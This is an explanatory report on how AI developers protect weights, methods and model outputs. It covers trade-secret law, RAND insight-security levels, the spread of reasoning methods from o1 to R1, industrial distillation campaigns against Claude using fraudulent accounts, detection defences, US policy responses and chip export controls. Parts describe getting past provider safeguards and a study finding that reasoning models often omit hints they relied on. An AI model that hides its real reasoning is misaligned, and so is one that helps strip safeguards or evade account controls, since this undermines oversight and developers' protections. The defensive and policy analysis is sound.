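A company can therefore act quickly against a former employee who copies files, but is much less likely to succeed against a competitor that hires its employees. Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what Li took, which is hard because nobody can tell by looking at a finished chatbot which training techniques went into it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* contrasts this with the theft of a customer list, which the victim notices when the competitor starts calling its customers.

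### Patents, copyright and licences

Other kinds of legal protection cover some of these gaps and open new ones.

| Protection | What it covers | What the owner gives up | What a competitor can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Weights, code, data and methods that the owner keeps confidential | The option of publishing | Discover the method independently or take apart a product |
| Patent | One specific invention | Secrecy, since the patent describes the invention | Use a different method, or wait for the patent to expire |
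| Copyright | Code and text, and possibly weights | Nothing | Write new code for the same method |
| Open licence | Use of the published files, on the licence's terms | Secrecy of those files | Study the files and build on them |

A patent is the only one of these that stops a competitor who had the same idea independently. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the protection usually ends 20 years after the application. Patents suit training methods poorly because competitors abroad could read the description, and the owner could rarely tell whether someone was using the method inside a private data centre. In 2014 the US Supreme Court also ruled that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable, so it is doubtful whether many mathematical methods can be patented. Google holds a patent on the transformer,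 but nearly every large developer has built on that design.

Copyright protects training code as written, but not the method the code carries out. Whether it protects weights is unsettled, because US law requires a human author and an optimisation program sets the weights. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the design, but those choices are hard to identify in any particular weight.

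Publishing a model's weights ends any trade secret in the weights and in whatever a skilled reader can work out from them, such as the number and size of the layers. The training data and training recipe can remain trade secrets if the developer withholds them, as many open-weight developers do.

An open licence can still set conditions. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping a copyright notice. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI added a condition to that licence requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Meta's Llama licence is more restrictive. It prohibits a list of uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

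How enforceable these conditions are depends partly on whether copyright covers weights. If it does, the owner can act against anyone who copies them outside the terms. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, and someone who gets the file from a third party may never have agreed to it. Either way, a licence doesn't help much against a criminal who runs the model at home.

### RAND's levels for protecting insights

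A lawsuit starts only after a secret has escaped, so a company that needs to keep a method secret has to prevent the leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale for weights to cover such methods, with five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker. These levels add to the protections for weights. A company that thinks attackers mainly want its weights might reasonably combine level 4 for weights with level 2 for insights.

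The study lists 44 ways for an attacker to get an insight, many of which do not involve hacking. Staff can give a method away in a conference talk, over dinner or on a screen that a visitor can see. The participating experts rated spying through people and exploiting weak procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The best insights are often especially exposed, because a short idea that improves many kinds of model is also easy to pass on and reuse.

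Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and many leading developers may already meet them. At level 3 a company formally classifies its information, divides its network into zones, checks its suppliers and runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can start on all of this now.

From level 2 upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means splitting information so that few people and computers hold all of it. For instance, a company might let researchers open a training recipe only if their work requires it, and keep a record of who has read it.

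At levels 4 and 5, staff work in isolated buildings shielded against radio signals, pass government-standard background checks, and accept restrictions on their travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without a government's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does. Protecting a method requires controlling how staff talk to each other, whereas a company can lock up a weights file and let them carry on working.

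Research would probably slow down. Two teams could spend months on the same dead end because neither is allowed to tell the other about it. Someone who knows only one part of a recipe may not recognise that a fault in that part comes from another. Researchers who want to publish, attend conferences or move freely between countries might go to a competitor and take their general knowledge with them. Whether the restrictions are worth these drawbacks depends on how long the secret would last without them.

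### From o1 to R1

The spread of reasoning models gives some idea of how long that is. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a hard American school mathematics competition, against 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy kept rising with more training by trial and error and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not publish the training method. It also showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

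DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, it published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model.

The core of the recipe is simple. DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics and coding. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, and each attempt earned a reward, mostly for reaching the right answer. DeepSeek then compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

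advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the 4 right ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always.

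Nobody showed the model how to reason in this experiment, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero. Its score on the competition that OpenAI had used rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check its own work, but they were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of clear reasoning, trained it further by trial and error, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 more examples, and then did more trial-and-error training. R1 scored 79.8 percent, about the same as the full version of o1.

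No public evidence shows that anyone stole OpenAI's code or documents. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data included many such answers, but denied including them on purpose. Copied answers may well have improved the base model, but they are a less likely source of DeepSeek's reasoning method, because OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning and R1-Zero improved without worked examples.

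DeepSeek seems to have worked out most of the method from its own earlier research and from public papers. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the technique of scoring each attempt at a problem against the model's other attempts. It also tried using a second model to grade each reasoning step and searching through a tree of possible steps, both of which many outsiders suspected OpenAI of doing, and reported that neither had worked well. Other groups developed similar methods around the same time or earlier. The Allen Institute for AI had described training on checkable answers in November 2024, and Moonshot AI published a reasoning model trained with a similar method on the same day as R1. OpenAI has never published its own method in full, so outsiders can't say how closely any of these resemble it.

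OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 also helped its competitors. Before then, a company that spent heavily on this kind of training didn't know whether it would work. Afterwards everyone knew that it did, roughly how large the gain was, and that the training involved trial and error and long chains of reasoning. Competitors could use this information to avoid spending money on the wrong approach, without any leak. It is hard to say how much time the announcement saved DeepSeek, which was already working on mathematical reasoning and might have developed the method anyway. I think it saved some, since three groups published similar methods within about four months of o1.

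None of these steps gave OpenAI a trade-secret claim over the method. OpenAI had announced the result itself, independent discovery is legal, and DeepSeek was free to publish its own work. OpenAI could have kept the secret longer only by not selling the model or by selling it without explaining why it was better.

DeepSeek's paper then made the method available to people who would not have discovered it. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect in a small model that played a number game, using about $30 of computing. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train six smaller models, some of which can run on a home computer. Secrecy had delayed well-funded laboratories by a few months, but it might have delayed everyone else for much longer if none of those laboratories had published the method.

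### What secrecy costs safety research

That difference is the best safety argument for keeping methods secret. A terrorist group or small criminal gang is unlikely to rediscover a training method but may be able to follow a published one. A developer can keep a method from such groups by staying silent, but only for as long as every other developer who knows it does the same. Because several competitors are working on similar methods and some are committed to publishing, the secrecy will often last only months.

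Secrecy also limits outside researchers, who could not test whether o1's written reasoning matched what the model was doing once OpenAI hid it. R1 displayed its reasoning in full, so they could study it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. R1 did so 39 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time.

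Developers could publish what helps safety and withhold what adds capability, and some work is easy to classify this way. A test for dangerous behaviour gives a competitor little help in building a stronger model. Other methods improve both safety and capability. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted. If its inventors had kept it secret, chatbots might have spread more slowly, but other developers would have had a worse way of making their models behave as intended.

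Secrecy can also hide a company's mistakes. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or a mistake the company wants to hide. Federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime. However, that protection does not cover an employee who goes to the press, and it may not cover one who reports a training method that is dangerous but legal.

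A developer can let an independent auditor examine its methods under a confidentiality agreement without losing its trade secrets, since sharing them this way is compatible with reasonable efforts to keep them secret. This gives up very little secrecy and would catch some of the errors that publication would. But only a few people see the methods, and other researchers cannot repeat the auditor's work or build on it.

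## Copying a model through its public interface: the distillation campaigns against Claude

A company can keep its weights and training methods secret, but it still has to give paying customers its model's answers. Competitors can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. During 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, mostly through fake accounts. The US government has backed the accusation, and China's government rejects it. Researchers disagree about how much distillation has helped the companies.

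### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 to make smaller versions of large models. They ran a large model, the teacher, on many inputs and trained a small one, the student, to give the same results. Developers still do this with their own models. Helen Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, gives the example of Gemini Flash in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google distils it from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper.

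In the original method, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns. Suppose the teacher is given "The patient has a" and assigns 60 percent to "fever" as the next word, 30 percent to "cough" and 10 percent to "rash". The student adjusts its weights until its probabilities are close to these, so it learns about three possible answers from a single example. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the word the model outputs.

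Outsiders therefore treat the teacher's answers as ordinary training text. They write a large number of prompts about a skill they want, such as fixing faults in software. They send the prompts to the teacher and save the answers, along with any reasoning the service reveals. Then they throw out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works, and fine-tune the student on the rest. For each answer, training reduces this quantity:

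loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 10 percent adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with a probability of 90 percent adds 0.1. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

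The teacher can also grade the student's work. DeepSeek's training of R1 relied on problems whose answers a program could check, which excludes most essays, designs and business advice. The teacher, a stronger model, can score attempts at these tasks against a list of criteria, and the student's developer can use the scores as rewards in trial-and-error training. The developer can also use the teacher to create practice tasks or pick the better of two answers. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but it affects how the student learns from a whole attempt.

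### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation works best when the teacher's answers show how to do the task. A student can imitate the steps in a worked solution to a programming problem, but it can't learn a fact that the teacher never mentions. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought their output was about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its style and had improved little on tasks that the collected answers did not cover.

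DeepSeek got a much better result with reasoning. Its R1 paper reports two ways of improving an open model with 32 billion weights. Trial-and-error training alone brought the model to 47 percent on the mathematics competition that OpenAI had used to test o1. Fine-tuning it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6 percent. The examples included R1's full reasoning, which helps explain why distillers try so hard to get the reasoning that closed models hide.

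Anthropic has also tested distillation on its own models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports significant gains in coding, data analysis, tool use and logical reasoning, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The report gives no figures, so outsiders can't compare these gains with DeepSeek's.

Safeguards are less likely than capabilities to transfer to the student. Some of Claude's protections are filters that run on Anthropic's machines, and a student can't learn a filter from the answers that pass through it. Claude's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but a student learns it only from examples of refusals, and someone collecting programming answers has little reason to include any. Better general reasoning, however, helps with almost every subject, and Anthropic found that distillation could make a student more capable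 in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either.

A distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe, because its developer can add safeguards, but publishing the weights would let anyone remove those safeguards. Wildeford and Bearman add in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that US companies may respond by taking more risks. A company that judges its own release by marginal risk can argue that people already have the distilled model.

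### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is a request and the model's answer.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
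| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, and coordinating several tools |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

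OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. It added that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning to combining generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

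In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting about 28 million Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to more than five times that number and added figures for four other companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
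| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought recordings of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

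Some companies also used their own customers' requests. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude and showed customers the answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek forwarded selected requests too. Customers probably did not know their data was going to an American company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera records of a single person. DeepSeek forwarded requests that contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

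All these figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China, so it has reasons to present the problem as serious. But three American companies independently reported similar behaviour. Toner thinks people exaggerate the importance of distillation, but she still says there is strong evidence that it is happening.

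### How much can distillation explain?

If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure come to 32 billion tokens. Developers train large models on roughly 20 trillion tokens, so this would be about 0.16 percent of a training set. The table shows the same calculation for other counts and compares each with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

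| Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Share of 20 trillion | Compared with 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February: 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.0015% | A fifth as many |
| Moonshot, February: 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.034% | 4 times as many |
| MiniMax, February: 13 million | 26 billion | 0.13% | 16 times as many |
| All three, February: 16 million | 32 billion | 0.16% | 20 times as many |
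| Alibaba, September: 151 million | 302 billion | 1.5% | 190 times as many |
| All five, September: 190 million | 380 billion | 1.9% | 240 times as many |

Claude's answers were a small share of all the text used to train these models, so they cannot have supplied most of the models' knowledge. The developers still needed trillions of tokens from elsewhere, a network design, and the chips and engineers to train it. But fine-tuning uses far less data than the first stage of training, and DeepSeek's experiment showed that 800,000 good examples can change a model's reasoning a great deal. MiniMax would have had 1.3 million exchanges left even if it had thrown away nine out of ten.

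By the same standard, the February figure for DeepSeek is too small to explain much. It also can't explain R1, which DeepSeek published a year earlier.

The estimate also depends on the assumed length of each exchange. An agent working on a large program may send tens of thousands of tokens with each request, and at 20,000 tokens per exchange the February total would be 1.6 percent of the training set. However, much of that text would be the same code sent repeatedly. Counting exchanges also overstates how much Claude wrote for student models to imitate, since Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

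Toner told the Senate committee that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip parts of training, but cannot copy a whole model. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies stay close behind American ones. The Chinese companies have inventive scientists, and they may also get secrets through hacking and from employees who change jobs. Anthropic puts more weight on distillation, arguing in its February post that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. A September advisory by three US agencies went further and treated distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

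Nobody outside the accused companies has the evidence to settle this. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the results. Wildeford and Bearman, who want strong action against distillation, concede that the size of the effect is unclear. Training on another model's answers doesn't always improve a model, because those answers can interact badly with its earlier training. The sums above fit Toner's view best. Distillation could account for a good part of a model's skill at coding or using tools, but for little of the work that has to come first.

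Timing also limits distillation, because the student model's developer can collect answers only once the teacher model is available. Distillation is therefore better for catching up than for getting ahead, and it doesn't work on a model that its developer keeps private. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

### Defences and what they cost users

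The main defence is to look for unusual patterns. A single request for a careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of nearly identical ones from coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such patterns, and tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts so it can ban them together.

Any such system will also flag some innocent customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fake, and its classifier catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fake accounts and about 50,000 real ones. Toner warns that stricter controls are likely to get in the way of normal business. University researchers would be especially likely to be flagged, because they often collect thousands of answers for legitimate studies. Most people accept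 distillation for research that doesn't lead to a competing product.

Identity checks make it harder to open large numbers of accounts. Anthropic asks for identification when it sees signs of abuse, and bans accounts that do not provide it. It has also tightened checks on the accounts it offers to students, security researchers and start-ups. Wildeford and Bearman propose identity checks for anyone who sends many requests through the API, much as banks check their customers. Most casual users would not be affected, but small companies would have more paperwork, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous might lose access.

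A developer can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the full version. With Fable 5.1, a version of its top publicly available model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Programmers who edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as removing a mistake, may need another method. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for users to see where an answer went wrong.

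A service can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them. A distiller then gets worse answers, but so does a customer whose request only looks suspicious. If the service doesn't say when it does this, the customer might blame the model they requested or, worse, rely on the answer.

Some of these measures seem to work. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results too poor. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. One developer's defences may therefore just send attackers to a competitor, which is a reason for developers to share information about attacks.

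The companies do share some information, but Toner reports that their lawyers advise them to limit it because competition law restricts cooperation between rivals. She wants the US Department of Justice to confirm that companies may work together on security. She also warns that companies could focus so much on distillation that they neglect other threats, such as hackers who use the same models to plan attacks.

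### The legal position

Distillation is legal when the owner of the teacher model allows it. The campaigns against Claude broke Anthropic's terms of service, which ban using Claude's answers to build competing models and don't allow access from China. Anthropic can close the accounts and could sue for breach of contract. But a company that buys recorded conversations from a vendor may never have accepted those terms, and an American judgment against a company that did would be hard to enforce in China.

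Copyright probably doesn't help Anthropic much. Text that a model writes on its own has no human author, so it generally has no copyright in the United States. A customer may own the parts of a conversation that they wrote, but that doesn't give Anthropic a claim.

Trade-secret law is less settled. A company that sells answers to the public can hardly call each answer a secret, and reverse engineering is legal. Anthropic could reply that lying about who you are is an improper way to get information. Its case would be stronger for the hidden reasoning, which it takes steps to keep from customers. Toner also suggests that a company that uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data may have acquired a trade secret improperly.

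Prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* considers it a better fit than trade-secret law because the companies used false credentials to get around restrictions. Arresting anyone in China would still be very difficult, so the article recommends sanctions instead.

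#### The companies' own training data

Many people find the complaints hypocritical, because American developers trained their models on other people's work without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Music publishers are suing it for $3 billion over songs, and a New York court is handling 12 copyright cases against OpenAI. When Anthropic published its accusations in February, Elon Musk accused it of stealing training data "at massive scale".

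Anthropic has defended training on copyrighted books and songs as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. According to Computer Weekly, it argued that training analyses statistical relationships between words and doesn't stop anyone selling the original work. Moonshot could make almost the same argument about statistical relationships. It would find it harder to argue that it does no harm to sales, because a cheap model trained on Claude's answers competes directly with Claude. Authors likewise complain that chatbots that write books compete with them.

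The Just Security article replies that the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that authors can sue Anthropic in an American court, while Anthropic has no comparable remedy against companies in China. The point about courts is stronger, since downloading pirated books is also dishonest. The article mainly argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military, whatever Anthropic has done. That seems right, and it supports action to protect national security, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has a better moral claim to its data than the authors had to their books.

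### The White House memorandum and the House bill

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government promises in the memorandum to tell American companies what it knows about the campaigns, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable.

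Kratsios also argued that distilled models fall short of the originals. In a passage quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he called distillation a "fragile" foundation and predicted that better defences would make the resulting models less reliable. But better defences can only make it harder to train new distilled models, and don't stop existing ones from working.

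The memorandum imposes no penalty, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that it would worry Chinese laboratories. A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before the memorandum came out. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply them with fake accounts, and would require a public list. Officials would then have to decide whether to put each company on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it. The president could also freeze the companies' assets in the United States.

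Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a threat is useful in bargaining only if the president can withdraw it. The measures also have drawbacks, since cloud providers would have to check their customers more carefully and a freeze on assets would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

Zhipu's record also suggests that the Entity List is a limited deterrent. The US government listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu ran its campaign against Claude about 17 months later. The listing had nothing to do with distillation, so Zhipu could not have got off the list by leaving Claude alone, but a company already on the list has less to lose from such a campaign.

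On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies reported that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

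### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific accusation concerns Kimi K3, the large open-weight model that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3. He added that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, answered with a joke, which Wallstreetcn reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic had in fact first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, a little over five weeks before K3. That is still too short to train such a large model from scratch, but it could be long enough to collect Fable's answers and use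 them in the last stage of fine-tuning.

China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies, and that some already lead the world. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models. The timing argument weakens the claim that Moonshot copied Fable, but Moonshot could still have been learning from older Claude models for months.

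Anthropic's September report supports that possibility. It describes Moonshot saving exchanges with Claude and extracting the reasoning to train its own models. The report puts the total at more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, some of which must have come too late for K3. It also says that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older and less capable line than Fable, and it doesn't say that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. Kratsios may have had other intelligence, but researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that nobody had produced evidence for the claim.

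According to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes identified itself as Claude. This suggests that its training data contained Claude's answers, but those could have come from chatbot conversations that people posted on the web.

The researchers who defended K3 pointed to its technical innovations. Moonshot could not have learned K3's new architecture from Claude's answers, which do not reveal how Anthropic builds its networks. But K3's skill at coding and using tools could have come from Claude, since Moonshot was collecting those abilities from it.

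The most likely explanation is that Moonshot designed and trained K3 largely by itself and used Claude's answers to improve it. There is much less public evidence for the specific claim about Fable. Because the weights are public, researchers can compare K3's answers with Claude's, but a close resemblance wouldn't show which Claude model the answers came from or how Moonshot got them. Moonshot's training records could show both, and how much those answers improved K3.

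## Chip controls and the lag of open-weight models

Moonshot still needed a large number of chips to train Kimi K3, whatever it learned from Claude's answers. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so chip controls may also delay the public release of models with a given capability. Researchers use "lag" to mean the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from two to ten months.

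### The controls and the ways around them

US companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip's processor. The US government has changed the rules several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, with a cap on volume, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. It kept the stricter rule for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, opposes H200 sales. According to its paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

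A Chinese company can avoid the licence rules by renting computing power from a foreign cloud service. Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but generally not when a customer logs in from abroad. Analysts measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Foreign cloud services provide China with about 1 million H100-equivalents this year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its policy unless cloud providers are required to check who their customers are.

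Smugglers also ship chips through companies in third countries. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C is about three quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's current chips are two and a half times as fast as the H100. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Limited memory supply accounts for much of this gap, but smuggling in memory would not close it. The research group Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China can supply in 2028, it would have roughly as much memory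 as Nvidia but still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power, because Nvidia would get about nine times as much from each gigabyte.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs and worked out how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the chips inside can use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate the mix of chips, and arrived at about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of an older model. This comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000, the top of which is an eighth of Colossus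 2's capacity.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | About 690,000 |
| Foreign cloud services used from China, 2026 | About 1 million |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million |
| Foreign cloud services used from China, end of 2027 | 2.8 million |
| Three million H200 chips, if China bought them | About 3 million |

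If these estimates are right, Chinese companies can rent about twelve times as much computing power abroad as Huawei has at Horinger. China is still far behind the United States, which has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with China's 10 percent or so (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

#### Why a shortage of chips doesn't stop training

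A single training run needs less hardware than these comparisons suggest. Its length is roughly:

time = operations needed ÷ (peak speed × share of the peak achieved)

Horinger's chips can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Suppose training uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the peak speed, and achieves 30 percent of that reduced peak. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Horinger could perform that many in about three days. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is much less certain, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about a month.

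Nobody would dedicate the whole site to one job, and linking all its buildings to do so would be hard. But the calculation suggests that a chip shortage does the most damage outside the final training run, by limiting the many experiments developers run beforehand and the number of customer requests they can answer afterwards. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

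Huawei's software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. They can still use domestic chips, at extra cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips.

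### How researchers measure the lag

The usual method starts from an open-weight model's test score and looks back for the first closed model that did as well:

lag = date of the open-weight model − date when a closed model first reached its score

Raschka (2026) applied this to an index that combines many general tests in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The same model was therefore about two or three months behind, depending on whether the lag is counted to its release or to 3 December.

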